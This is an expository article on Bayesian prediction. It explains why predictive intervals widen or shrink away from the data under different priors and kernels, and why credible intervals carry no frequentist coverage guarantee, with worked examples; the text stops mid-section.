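# Why Bayesian predictions become less certain away from the data, and why their intervals carry no coverage guarantee

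## What a Bayesian prediction is, and what its interval says

Bayesian statistics uses probability distributions to describe unknown quantities. An analyst starts with a distribution over the possible values of an unknown quantity, observes data, and revises the distribution using Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. To predict a new outcome, the analyst averages the predictions from all the values that remain possible, giving more weight to the more probable ones. The result is a distribution of outcomes, which people usually summarise as a range, such as an interval with a 95% probability of containing the outcome.

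Plots of these predictions often show a narrow band where there are data and a wide band where there are none, although some Bayesian models become more certain far from their data. What makes the band widen when it does? If the band is labelled "95%", what does that mean, and should anyone expect 95 out of 100 such intervals to contain the truth?

### From a prior to a prediction

The chapter *Posterior Inference & Prediction* in the textbook Bayes Rules has a small example that includes every part of a Bayesian prediction. The unknown is $\pi$, the proportion of artists in major US modern art museums who were born in 1965 or later. The *prior* is the distribution over $\pi$ before the data come in. Here it is a Beta distribution, which has density proportional to $\pi^{a-1}(1-\pi)^{b-1}$ between 0 and 1. With $a=4$ and $b=6$, it has a mean of 0.4 and puts most of its probability between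 about 0.1 and 0.7, a vague guess that younger artists are in the minority.

The data are 100 artists from the Museum of Modern Art in New York, of whom 14 were born in 1965 or later. The *likelihood* is the probability of these data under each candidate value of $\pi$, and it is proportional to $\pi^{14}(1-\pi)^{86}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two. Writing $\theta$ for any unknown parameter and $D$ for the data,

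$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)},$$

where the denominator only makes the total probability equal one. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the distribution after conditioning on the data. In the museum example the product is proportional to $\pi^{17}(1-\pi)^{91}$, which is a Beta(18, 92) distribution. Updating has come down to adding counts: 4 + 14 and 6 + 86. The prior weighs as much as ten imaginary artists against a hundred real ones.

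The posterior mean is 0.164. Cutting 2.5% of the probability off each end of the posterior leaves the range from 0.10 to 0.24. This is a 95% *credible interval*, meaning that it contains 95% of the posterior probability, given the observed data. Some analysts prefer the shortest interval that contains 95%, which differs from this equal-tailed one when the posterior is lopsided, but here the difference is slight.

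Now suppose that 20 more artists arrive. How many were born in 1965 or later? The obvious answer is 16% of 20, or about 3, and the obvious way to attach a spread to it is to treat the 20 artists as 20 tosses of a coin with a known bias of 0.164. That ignores the fact that nobody knows the bias. The *posterior predictive distribution* takes it into account by averaging the prediction under each parameter value over the posterior:

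$$p(y_* \mid D) = \int p(y_* \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta,$$

where $y_*$ is the future outcome. A computer can carry out this average by simulation. The manual for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, gives the recipe in Stan's *Posterior Predictive Sampling*: draw a parameter value from the posterior, then draw an outcome from the model with that value in it, and repeat. In the museum example the first three draws of $\pi$ were 0.130, 0.176 and 0.221, and the outcomes that followed were 2, 3 and 5 artists. After 20,000 rounds, the middle 80% of the outcomes ran from 1 to 6.

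The predicted counts vary for two reasons, and the plug-in calculation includes only the first. Even if $\pi$ were known, the count among 20 artists would vary by chance. Each draw of $\pi$ from the posterior also shifts the centre around which the count varies. When the posterior is based on 100 artists, this second effect is small. The chance of finding eight or more is 1.7% by averaging over the posterior and 1.0% by plugging in its mean. The effect is much larger with few data. The textbook gives the example of another analyst who has the same prior but has seen only ten artists, none of them born in 1965 or later. That posterior is Beta(4, 16), with a mean of 0.2 and a 95% credible interval from 6% to 40%. Averaging over it gives a 9.2% chance of eight or more among the next 20, while plugging in the mean gives 3.2%, which understates the chance implied by the analyst's own posterior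 by a factor of almost three.

For a single further artist, however, averaging gives the same forecast as plugging in the posterior mean, because the distribution of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on its probability. Averaging widens the forecast when several outcomes depend on the same unknown $\pi$, because an error about $\pi$ shifts them all in the same direction. It also widens the forecast when the outcome is a measurement on a continuous scale.

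The two sources of spread have standard names. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the spread in the outcome that would remain under the chosen model if its parameters were known. *Epistemic uncertainty* is the spread in the prediction that comes from not knowing the parameters or the function. More data shrink the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part, which remains as long as the analyst keeps the same model.

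### An interval for the curve and an interval for the next observation

Most of the models in this subject predict an outcome $y$ from an input $x$. They assume that $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $f$ is a function and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A prediction at $x$ can be about $f(x)$, the value of the underlying curve, or about $y$, the next noisy measurement at that input. Each has its own 95% interval, and the interval for $y$ is wider.

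The lecture notes in Lancaster University's *Bayesian statistics* work through the simplest case, in which there is no input and the curve is a single unknown mean. If the posterior for the mean has variance $\sigma_p^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, a new measurement has predictive variance $\sigma_p^2 + \sigma^2$. As data accumulate, the first term goes to zero and the second stays the same. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and the prior is flat enough to have no influence, then after 4 measurements the 95% interval for the mean is the estimate plus or minus 1.96, and the 95% interval for the next measurement is the estimate plus or minus 4.38. After 100 measurements, the half-widths are 0.39 and 3.94, and the second cannot fall below 3.92 however much data is added.

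An interval for the mean after those 100 measurements would contain only about 15% of new measurements, so someone who mistook it for a prediction interval would wrongly conclude that the model was far too confident. This mistake is easy to make when reading a plot. For example, several of the bands plotted in the textbook chapter *Regression*, by Rasmussen and Williams, are for the noise-free function. To get a band for new data, one adds the noise variance to the variance of $f(x)$ before taking the square root.

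The two intervals also differ in how easily we can check them. We can check a predictive interval by counting how many new observations fall inside it. For this reason, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026), a review of how physicists quantify uncertainty in machine learning, concentrates on predictive uncertainty. Outside simulations, nobody observes $f(x)$ itself, so a claim about the curve depends more on the model.

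In the usual setup, the noise is equally large everywhere, so intervals widen away from the data because uncertainty about $f(x)$ grows. How this uncertainty changes depends on the model, and *Regression* describes two of the standard patterns. In a linear model, it grows with the magnitude of the input. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. With the usual choice of covariance, its error bars grow with distance from the training points until they are as wide as they were under the prior.

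Other Bayesian models do not always become less certain away from the data. The relevance vector machine is a Bayesian regression that builds its curve from a limited set of basis functions. When these are localised bumps, its predictive variance is larger close to the data and smaller far away, according to *A Joint introduction to Gaussian Processes and Relevance Vector Machines* (2020). Bayesian neural networks can also fail to become less certain. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested networks that were trained on some regions of a function and queried on the rest, and two of them showed none of the expected rise in uncertainty. *Ribbon* (2026), which presents a recent approximation method, states that uncertainty can increase where data constrain the fit weakly, but that the method does not guarantee this for every architecture.

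Two models can fit the data almost equally well and still give very different intervals away from it. *Inference at the data's edge* (2024) compares a Gaussian process with kernel regularized least squares, a penalised regression that uses the same kind of similarity function but is not a full Bayesian model. Over the observed inputs, from −3 to 1, the two produce nearly identical curves and 95% bands. Beyond 1, the Gaussian process band widens towards complete ignorance, while the kernel regularized least squares band collapses. The band from a quadratic regression also widens, but only as an arithmetical consequence of large values of $x$. A wide band far from the data is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model's uncertainty accounts for how far it is extrapolating.

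### Two statements with the same number in them

The museum interval means that, given these 100 artists and this prior, the probability is 95% that $\pi$ lies between 0.10 and 0.24. In 1937 the statistician Jerzy Neyman laid the formal foundation for a different kind of interval, the *confidence interval*. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value for at least 95% of repeated datasets, whatever that value is. A procedure's *coverage* is the proportion of repeated datasets for which its interval contains the true value, with the true data source held fixed.

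| | 95% credible interval | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Given these data, the parameter lies in this interval with probability 95% | In at least 95% of repeated datasets, the procedure gives an interval that contains the true value |
| Fixed | The data, and so the endpoints | The true parameter value |
| Random | The parameter, under the posterior | The dataset, and so the endpoints |
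| What it needs | A prior and a likelihood | A guarantee that holds at every possible parameter value |

A 95% predictive interval contains 95% of the posterior predictive distribution given the observed data. Its coverage is the proportion of intervals that contain the new observation when both the dataset and that observation are drawn repeatedly.

Given the museum data, the posterior probability that $\pi$ is below 0.20 is 84.9%. The frequentist calculation assumes that $\pi$ is 0.20 and gives an 8% probability that a sample of 100 would contain 14 or fewer artists born in 1965 or later. Both figures are correct, but they are probabilities of different things, so neither is an estimate of the other.

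Credible and confidence intervals are easy to confuse because they can have the same endpoints. For a normal mean with known noise and a flat prior, the 95% credible interval and the standard 95% confidence interval are both the sample mean plus or minus $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The Psychonomic Society's *Confidence intervals?* describes a survey in which respondents endorsed an average of about 3.5 incorrect readings of a confidence interval. The options included the reading that the true mean lies between the two reported endpoints with 95% probability. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Abraham Lincoln and confidence intervals* (2024), includes the words "repeated sampling" or "averaging over repeated samples" when describing a confidence interval to prevent this confusion.

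Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, use an old example to show how misleading it can be to read a procedure's success rate as the probability that one particular interval is right. A ten-metre submersible is lost, and rescuers must locate the hatch at its exact midpoint from two bubbles that rise from random points along its length. One rule takes the stretch between the bubbles. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so the bubbles straddle it half the time, and the rule is a valid 50% confidence procedure. But if the bubbles surface half a metre apart, the hatch could be anywhere in a stretch of 9.5 metres, and across all cases with that spacing the rule succeeds only about 5% of the time. If they surface nine metres apart, the rule is certain to succeed. Reporting "50%" in either case would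 ignore the spacing, which the rescuers can see. A Bayesian with a flat prior takes the middle half of the positions that remain possible, which is right half the time at every spacing. Neyman would not have objected to this criticism of the "50%". When he considered whether the stated probability applies to one particular interval after the data are in, he wrote that the answer is "obviously in the negative".

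A credible interval also has a coverage, because it is the output of a procedure, but Haußmann and colleagues note that in general nothing forces this coverage to equal the stated probability. For the analyst who saw ten artists and used the Beta(4, 6) prior, the lowest possible 95% interval comes from a count of zero and starts at 6%. If the true proportion were 5%, no sample of ten artists would give an interval that contained it. The coverage at that value is therefore zero, although each interval holds exactly 95% of its posterior. The prior gave proportions below 6% only about one chance in 800, and the intervals do cover 95% of the time when averaged over true values drawn from that prior. But that average does not guarantee 95% coverage for a particular museum, such as one where the proportion is 5%.

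## How the variance grows in a linear model

In a linear model with Gaussian noise, Bayes' rule gives an exact formula for the predictive variance. The curve $f(x) = \phi(x)^\top w$ is a weighted sum of features, which are fixed functions of the input $x$. For a straight line, $\phi(x) = (1, x)$ and the weights $w$ are the intercept and the slope. The model only has to be linear in the weights, so $\phi$ may also include $x^2$ or any other fixed function of $x$.

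### Deriving the formula

Suppose the noise has a known variance $\sigma^2$, and the prior on the weights is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$. The diagonal of $\Sigma_0$ holds the prior variance of each weight, and the other entries describe how the weights vary together. Collect the $n$ outcomes in a vector $y$ and their features in a matrix $X$, with one row per observation. Evans (2021), in *Introduction to Bayesian Inference & Gaussian Processes*, starts from the logarithm of Bayes' rule, in which the likelihood and the prior add:

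$$\log p(w \mid D) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}(y - Xw)^\top (y - Xw) - \frac{1}{2} w^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} w + \text{const}.$$

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms in $w$ gives

$$\log p(w \mid D) = -\frac{1}{2} w^\top \left(\Sigma_0^{-1} + \frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}\right) w + \frac{1}{\sigma^2} w^\top X^\top y + \text{const}.$$

This is a quadratic function of $w$, and a distribution whose log density is quadratic (and peaks somewhere) is Gaussian. The squared term determines the posterior covariance $S$, and the linear term then determines the posterior mean $m$:

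$$S = \left(\Sigma_0^{-1} + \frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} S X^\top y.$$

The inverse of a covariance matrix is a precision matrix, so the first formula adds the prior's precision to the precision from the data.

The remaining step is to go from the weights to a prediction. One could work through the integral over the posterior, but the University of Edinburgh's *Bayesian inference and prediction* takes a shorter route. Since $f(x)$ is a linear combination of Gaussian weights, it is itself Gaussian, with mean $\phi(x)^\top m$ and variance $\phi(x)^\top S \phi(x)$. A new observation adds independent noise, so its variance is

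$$\operatorname{Var}(y_* \mid x, D) = \sigma^2 + \phi(x)^\top S\, \phi(x).$$

Only the second term of the variance depends on $x$, and $x$ enters that term through the features alone, because $S$ is the same at every input. In a straight-line model, one of the features is $x$ itself, which has no upper limit.

### Three points and a line

The textbook chapter *Regression* illustrates the model with three training points, a noise variance of 1, and independent $N(0,1)$ priors on the intercept and slope. If the three inputs are −1, 0 and 1, the arithmetic is short. The entries of $X^\top X$ are the number of points (3), the sum of the inputs (0) and the sum of their squares (2). Adding the prior precision and inverting gives

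$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 3+1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2+1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(y_* \mid x, D) = 1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{x^2}{3}.$$

The variance is 1.25 at $x=0$ (standard deviation 1.12), 4.25 at $x=3$ (standard deviation 2.06), and about 34.6 at $x=10$ (standard deviation 5.88). At $x=10$, the 95% interval for a new observation is therefore the prediction plus or minus 11.5.

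Lines drawn from the posterior vary in their height at $x=0$, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and in their slope, with a standard deviation of 0.58. An error in the height shifts the line by the same amount everywhere, while an error in the slope shifts it by the slope error times the distance from $x=0$. A slope error of 0.58 therefore moves the line by 0.58 at $x=1$, by 1.7 at $x=3$ and by 5.8 at $x=10$. Far from the data, the standard deviation grows in proportion to distance, and the variance grows with the square of the distance.

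The three observations near the origin still reduce the predictive variance at $x=10$, from $1 + 1 + 100 = 102$ to a third of that. This is possible because the model assumes that the slope at 10 is the same as the slope between −1 and 1.

The variance in this formula does not depend on the distance to the nearest observation. Suppose that five observations are at −10 and five at 10, with a noise variance of 1 and a prior flat enough to ignore. The variance of the line is then 0.1 at $x=0$, in the middle of the gap, and 0.2 at the observations. Data at both ends constrain a straight line most in the middle, even if there are no observations there. In *Bayesian linear regression*, Minka (1998) plots a more extreme case, a line forced through the origin and fitted to three points, and concludes that predictions are reliable only near the training data. That is sensible advice, but the variance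 in this model is smallest at the origin, wherever the data are.

### The flat-prior limit and the classical formula

As the prior becomes wider, its precision goes to zero and $S$ approaches $\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$. In the three-point example, the predictive variance becomes

$$1 + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{x^2}{2},$$

which is 51.3 at $x=10$. Classical regression has a formula for the variance of a prediction error that makes no use of a prior:

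$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\right),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the inputs. With $n=3$, $\bar{x}=0$ and a sum of squares of 2, the two expressions are identical.

The proof in Penn State's *More Regression* shows the same pattern by treating the line as fixed and the estimates as varying over repeated datasets. The estimated height at $\bar{x}$ and the estimated slope are independent, with variances $\sigma^2/n$ and $\sigma^2/\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})^2$. In the prediction's variance, the slope's variance is multiplied by the squared distance from $\bar{x}$. More widely spread inputs increase the sum of squares, so the prediction's variance grows more slowly with distance.

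In real data, noise often makes the widening hard to see. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction* fits a line to skin cancer mortality by latitude in 49 US states. The 95% interval for the line is 11 deaths per 10 million people wide at 40 degrees north, close to the mean latitude of 39.5, and 29.9 wide at 28 degrees. The interval for a single location widens only from 77.7 to 82.5, because most of its width is noise at both latitudes. The lesson also restricts the formula to inputs within the range of the data. The formula can still be calculated beyond that range, but no observation supports the assumption that the relationship remains a straight line.

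The difference between 34.6 and 51.3 at $x=10$ is due entirely to the $N(0,1)$ priors, and their effect depends on the units. Minka objects to priors of this kind because a change of measurement scale can alter the conclusions. Suppose $x$ was in metres and the analyst converts it to centimetres but leaves the priors alone. The inputs are now −100, 0 and 100, the slope has a posterior variance of 1/20,001, and the predictive variance at the same physical point is 51.2 instead of 34.6. The same slope prior now allows much steeper slopes per metre, so it has almost the same effect as a flat prior.

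### Adding a squared term

Now give the model a third feature, $x^2$, with its own $N(0,1)$ prior on the coefficient. The same three inputs lead to

$$\operatorname{Var}(y_* \mid x, D) = 1 + \frac{3}{8} - \frac{x^2}{6} + \frac{x^4}{2}.$$

Near the data, this is close to the straight-line result. Farther away, the $x^4$ term dominates, because the formula squares the feature $x^2$ just as it squared $x$.

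| Input | Straight line, N(0,1) priors | Straight line, flat prior | Quadratic, N(0,1) priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 (1.12) | 1.33 (1.15) | 1.38 (1.17) |
| 1 | 1.58 (1.26) | 1.83 (1.35) | 1.71 (1.31) |
| 3 | 4.25 (2.06) | 5.83 (2.42) | 40.4 (6.35) |
| 10 | 34.6 (5.88) | 51.3 (7.16) | 4,985 (70.6) |

Each cell gives the predictive variance, with the standard deviation in brackets. At $x=10$ the quadratic model's standard deviation is twelve times that of the line with the same priors. In general, the variance for a polynomial trend of degree $m$ grows as a polynomial of degree $2m$ (Cowden, 1963, *The Perils of Polynomials*). Far enough from the data, doubling the distance doubles the standard deviation for a line, quadruples it for a quadratic and multiplies it by eight for a cubic.

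The rate at which the error bars widen therefore depends on the features the analyst chose. At $x=1$ the straight line and the quadratic have nearly the same error bars, so three observations between −1 and 1 would give an analyst little basis for choosing between the two rates.

### The width does not depend on the outcomes

The outcomes $y$ appear in the formula for the posterior mean but not in the formula for $S$. The spread of the posterior depends only on the inputs, the noise variance and the prior, so an analyst could calculate the width of the error bars before measuring any outcomes.

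At the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the outcomes −1, 0, 1 lie on a line, while the outcomes 9, −20, 11 are far from any line. Both datasets give a posterior mean of 0 for the intercept and 2/3 for the slope, so both give the same prediction at $x=3$, which is 2 with a standard deviation of 2.06, and the same band everywhere else. In the second dataset the middle observation is 20 noise standard deviations from the fitted line, but this misfit doesn't widen the interval because the noise variance is fixed at 1.

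New data cannot widen the band either, even when they disagree badly with the old data. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) states that in this model the predictive variance never rises with a new observation and tends to $\sigma^2$ as the data accumulate. It reaches that limit only if the inputs keep adding information about every weight. If all the new observations in the three-point example were at $x=0$, the slope's variance would stay at 1/3 and the variance at $x=10$ would never fall below 34.3.

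A plot would reveal the misfit in 9, −20, 11, but a wrong model can also fit well, which is more troublesome. Suppose the true curve is $f(x) = x^2$ and the noise is zero in all three measurements, so the outcomes are 1, 0, 1. The fitted line is flat at 0.5, and every observation lies within half a noise standard deviation of it. At $x=10$ the model predicts 0.5 with a standard deviation of 5.88, but the true value is 100, about 17 standard deviations away. The band widens in proportion to distance, while the error grows with distance squared. Given the same outcomes, the quadratic model predicts 50 with a standard deviation of 71, so its prediction is less than one standard deviation from the true value. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) analyses the general case of a line fitted to data with a quadratic term. The posterior settles on the best straight-line approximation, and its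 spread depends on how much weight the analyst gives the data, with no allowance for the missing curvature.

This causes a problem when researchers use the variance to decide where to measure next. According to *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022), the optimal sequence of inputs in Bayesian polynomial regression does not depend on the outcomes so far, so it is the same whether or not the model is wrong. For a straight line on an interval, the standard criterion is to minimise the volume of the posterior over the weights. This puts half of the measurements at each end, so they cannot reveal any curvature in between.

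The same property holds for Gaussian processes with a fixed kernel (the function that gives the prior covariance between values at two inputs). *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design* (Jarl, Scragg and Bånkestad, 2026) lists it as one of two limitations of choosing measurements by variance. The paper's remedy uses the outcomes, through the posterior mean, to place more measurements where the estimated function changes quickly.

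### What changes when the noise variance is unknown

In practice an analyst rarely knows $\sigma^2$, and estimating it gives the outcomes a way to affect the width. Banerjee, in *Bayesian Linear Model*, derives the result for a convenient prior in which the weights have covariance $\sigma^2 V$ and $\sigma^2$ has an inverse-gamma distribution, a standard choice for variances, with parameters $a$ and $b$. The predictive distribution is then a Student $t$, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, with squared scale

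$$\frac{b^*}{a^*}\left(1 + \phi(x)^\top V^* \phi(x)\right), \qquad V^* = (V^{-1} + X^\top X)^{-1}.$$

Here $a^* = a + n/2$ depends on the data only through the number of observations, $n$, while $b^*$ increases as the outcomes move farther from the model's prior predictions. The outcomes enter through the factor $b^*/a^*$, which is the same at every input. The bracket depends on $x$ but not on the outcomes.

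With $V$ equal to the identity matrix and $a=b=2$, the bracket in the three-point example is again $1 + 1/4 + x^2/3$. The outcomes −1, 0, 1 give $b^*/a^* = 0.67$, and 9, −20, 11 give 86.4. The second dataset's band is therefore 11.4 times as wide as the first's at every input. Both bands are 5.3 times as wide at $x=10$ as at $x=0$, the same ratio as with known noise.

The flat-prior version has the same structure. *Introduction to Bayesian Regression* predicts the body fat of 252 men from their waist measurements and replaces $\sigma^2$ in the classical formula with the sum of squared residuals divided by $n-2$. This estimate, 23.8, scales the band equally at every waist size. Student-$t$ processes do something similar for distributions over functions. *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes* (2014) calls it "somewhat disappointing" that the Gaussian version's predictive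 covariance does not depend on the observed outcomes. The Student-$t$ version multiplies that covariance by a single factor, which exceeds 1 when the outcomes vary more than expected under the prior.

When the noise variance changes, the pattern stays exactly the same only if the prior on the weights is flat or scales with the noise, as Banerjee's does. If the priors stay at $N(0,1)$ while the noise variance rises to 100, the band at $x=10$ is only 1.4 times as wide as at $x=0$, because noise makes up most of the width near the data. The absolute variance still grows with $x^2$.

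Learning the noise variance also does not correct for a misfit that the data do not show. For the outcomes 1, 0, 1 from the curve $x^2$, the factor $b^*/a^*$ falls from its starting value of 1 to 0.71 because the points lie close to the fitted line. The heavier tails of the $t$ distribution roughly cancel this reduction, and the 95% interval at $x=10$ is $0.5 \pm 11.8$, compared with $\pm 11.5$ when the noise was known. The true curve is at 100 there, outside both intervals.

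## How the prior decides whether the variance grows, levels off or shrinks

The uncertainty band around a straight-line model widens without limit away from the data, but other priors over functions give bands of other shapes. Gaussian process regression makes these priors easy to compare because one formula gives the variance for every Gaussian prior. The analyst chooses the kernel $k(x, x')$, the prior covariance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$, instead of listing features.

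### Prior variance minus what the data explain

Take a prior mean of zero and one observation, $y_1 = f(x_1) + \varepsilon$, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. If an analyst predicts $f(x)$ by some multiple $c\,y_1$ of the observation, the error has variance

$$k(x,x) - 2c\,k(x,x_1) + c^2\left(k(x_1,x_1) + \sigma^2\right).$$

The best choice is $c = k(x,x_1)/(k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2)$, and it leaves a variance of

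$$k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}.$$

With this $c$ the error has no correlation with $y_1$. For jointly Gaussian quantities, zero correlation means independence, so the expression is also the posterior variance of $f(x)$. The general formula, which *Regression* derives by conditioning a joint Gaussian distribution on $n$ observations, has the same form:

$$\operatorname{Var}(f(x) \mid D) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_x.$$

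Here $k_x$ is the vector of prior covariances between $f(x)$ and the function's values at the training inputs, $K$ is the matrix of prior covariances among those values, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term is the prior variance at $x$. The second term, which is never negative, is the amount by which the observations reduce that variance.

The linear model is a special case with kernel $\phi(x)^\top \Sigma_0\, \phi(x')$. For the line fitted to three points at −1, 0 and 1, the kernel is $1 + xx'$. At $x=3$ the prior variance is 10 and the observations explain 6.75 of it, leaving 3.25, as in the earlier formula. At $x=10$ they explain 67.4 out of 101. In a linear model, then, the explained part grows with distance, and the band widens because the prior variance grows faster. If the prior variance is the same everywhere, the band can widen only because the explained part shrinks.

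The table compares four priors after a single observation at $x=0$ with noise variance 0.1. Each has a prior variance of 1 at that input, so the posterior variance there is $1 - 1/1.1 \approx 0.09$ in all four cases.

| Input | Squared exponential, $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$ | Random walk, $1+\min(x,x')$ | Straight line, $1+xx'$ | One bump, $e^{-x^2/2}e^{-x'^2/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
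| 1 | 0.67 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 2.09 | 4.09 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 10.09 | 100.09 | almost 0 |

Each cell gives the variance of $f(x)$, excluding noise. After a measurement at $x=0$, these priors give error bars of indistinguishable width there, but at $x=10$ the standard deviation ranges from almost zero to 10.

### Levelling off at the prior variance

The squared-exponential kernel, the usual default, gives a covariance that depends only on the distance between two inputs and falls quickly towards zero as that distance grows. In the table, the variance at distance $x$ from the observation is $1 - e^{-x^2}/1.1$, so two units away the observation reduces the prior variance by less than 2%. Farther out, the variance levels off at 1.

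The textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* fits a Gaussian process to eight noise-free points on a sine wave. The error bars shrink to zero at each point and widen in between. Beyond the last point, the variance returns to its prior value of 1 and the predicted curve to the prior mean of zero. According to the chapter, such extrapolations can't be trusted far outside the data, but they are at least predictable, unlike those of a polynomial.

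The same thing happens in a gap between observations. In the earlier example, with five observations at −10, five at 10 and a noise variance of 1, the squared-exponential kernel from the table gives a variance of 0.17 at the observations and 1.00 halfway between them. The straight line, by contrast, had its lowest variance at the midpoint.

The variance can level off at a value that is far too low. If we fit this kernel to the outcomes 1, 0, 1 from the curve $x^2$, again assuming a noise variance of 1, the model predicts 0 at $x=10$, with a 95% interval of ±2.8 for a new measurement. The curve is at 100 there, about 71 standard deviations from the prediction, compared with 17 for the straight line. Under the squared-exponential prior, the function is very unlikely to be more than a few units from zero at any given $x$.

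The faster the covariance fades with distance, the faster the variance levels off. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) lists many alternative kernels. The rational quadratic kernel, a mixture of squared exponentials with different widths, decays slowly. With the kernel $(1+(x-x')^2)^{-1/2}$, the variance after the single observation is 0.82 at a distance of 2 and reaches 0.99 only at a distance of 10. Other kernels have zero covariance beyond some distance, and there the variance exactly equals the prior variance.

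A constant prior variance does not guarantee that the posterior variance levels off, though. Rasmussen and Williams also describe a kernel for periodic functions, which makes the function's values one full period apart identical. An observation at 0 then reduces the variance to 0.09 at every multiple of the period, however far away. This is reasonable only if the function really is periodic.

### Growing without limit

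The random walk in the table is a Wiener process, the continuous version of adding independent steps, with an uncertain starting level. Its prior variance increases by 1 for every unit of $x$. Beyond the last observation, the posterior mean stays flat and the variance rises in proportion to the distance from that observation, wherever it lies, because the later steps are independent of the earlier ones. Between observations, the posterior mean is a simple kind of spline that joins the estimated values with straight segments.

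Smoother splines correspond to priors whose variance grows faster. The usual prior for cubic splines treats the slope as a random walk. Integrating the slope gives a function whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, as it does for some neural networks. Under this spline prior, the posterior mean continues in a straight line beyond the last observation.

With a polynomial kernel, the variance grows at a rate set by the kernel's degree, as it did in the quadratic model. Rasmussen and Williams call these kernels "a rather strange choice" for regression because the prior variance rises steeply once the input exceeds 1 in size. The variance also depends on where the analyst puts zero on the input scale. Adding 100 to every input changes what a fixed polynomial prior implies about the function, but not what a squared-exponential prior implies.

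### Shrinking to the noise level

The last column of the table is for the model $f(x) = w\,e^{-x^2/2}$, a single bump at 0 whose height $w$ has an $N(0,1)$ prior. One observation at the centre reduces the variance of $w$ from 1 to $1/(1+10) \approx 0.09$, so the variance of the function is about $0.09\,e^{-x^2}$. This variance is largest at the observation and falls towards zero away from it.

This single-bump model has the same covariance with $f(0)$ as the squared exponential, $e^{-x^2/2}$. The observation therefore reduces the variance by the same amount under both priors, and the two posterior means are identical. If the outcome is 2, both models predict 0.02 at $x=3$. However, the 95% interval for a new measurement there is ±2.06 under the squared exponential and ±0.62 under the single bump, which is the width from noise alone. The difference comes entirely from the prior variance at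 $x=3$, which is 1 under the squared exponential and about 0.0001 under the bump model, where the signal at that input was almost certain to be near zero even before the observation.

The variance also shrinks in a model with many bumps once $x$ moves beyond all of them. The relevance vector machine, which usually places its bumps on the training inputs and keeps only a few, has this problem. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005), in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, trace its shrinking error bars to this prior. They propose adding one more bump at the test input for each prediction, with a prior variance equal to the variance of the observed outcomes. In the one-bump example, adding a bump with prior variance 1 at $x=3$ raises the variance there from 0.00001 to 1.00.

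The repair improved the predictive distributions on two datasets. For Boston house prices, the average negative log density of the test outcomes, for which lower is better, fell from 0.469 to 0.408. The squared error hardly changed, which suggests that most of the gain came from better error bars. A full Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel reached 0.219, though it also predicted the outcomes more accurately. The repaired model needs the whole training set for each prediction, so it loses the efficiency that made the original attractive. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela offer it mainly to demonstrate the cause of the problem.

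Their derivation of the squared-exponential kernel helps to locate that cause. Suppose we space bumps evenly along the whole input line and let their number go to infinity, scaling down the prior variance of each weight to compensate. The result is exactly a squared-exponential kernel, whose width is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of the bumps. The local shape of the bumps therefore doesn't make the variance shrink, as long as there are bumps everywhere.

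Even with infinitely many features, the error bars eventually shrink if the features are concentrated in one region, because the prior variance decays away from that region. Rasmussen and Williams work out the case in which the centres of the bumps follow a Gaussian distribution around zero, which gives a squared exponential kernel multiplied by a factor that decays away from zero. With bumps of width 1 and centres with a standard deviation of 3, the prior variance at $x=10$ is 0.5% of its value at 0.

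A finite set of features can also make the model certain far from the data, even when the features are not local. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Gaussian Processes and Kernels* point out that with $K$ basis functions, knowing the function at only $K$ inputs is usually enough to know it everywhere. For example, two exact values determine a line, so its variance is zero even a million units away. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela also tried features of the form $\log(1+|x-x_j|^2)$, which grow without limit, and in their example the uncertainty still did not grow away from the data. Under a squared-exponential kernel, no finite number of observations fixes the function at any other input.

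### How error bars follow the density of the data

All the examples so far have one observation or a few. Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, asked what happens with many, spread unevenly over the inputs. Working at Aston University, they studied models with a fixed set of features and considered first what a single observation does. At its own input, it reduces the variance of the function to

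$$\sigma^2\,\frac{r}{1+r},$$

where $r$ is the ratio of the prior variance to the noise variance. In the table $r$ is 10, which gives 0.09. Since $r/(1+r)$ is always below 1, one observation is enough to bring the variance of the function below the noise variance, however vague the prior was. The width of the dip around the observation depends on the prior covariance, and an input that has zero covariance with every training input keeps its prior variance.

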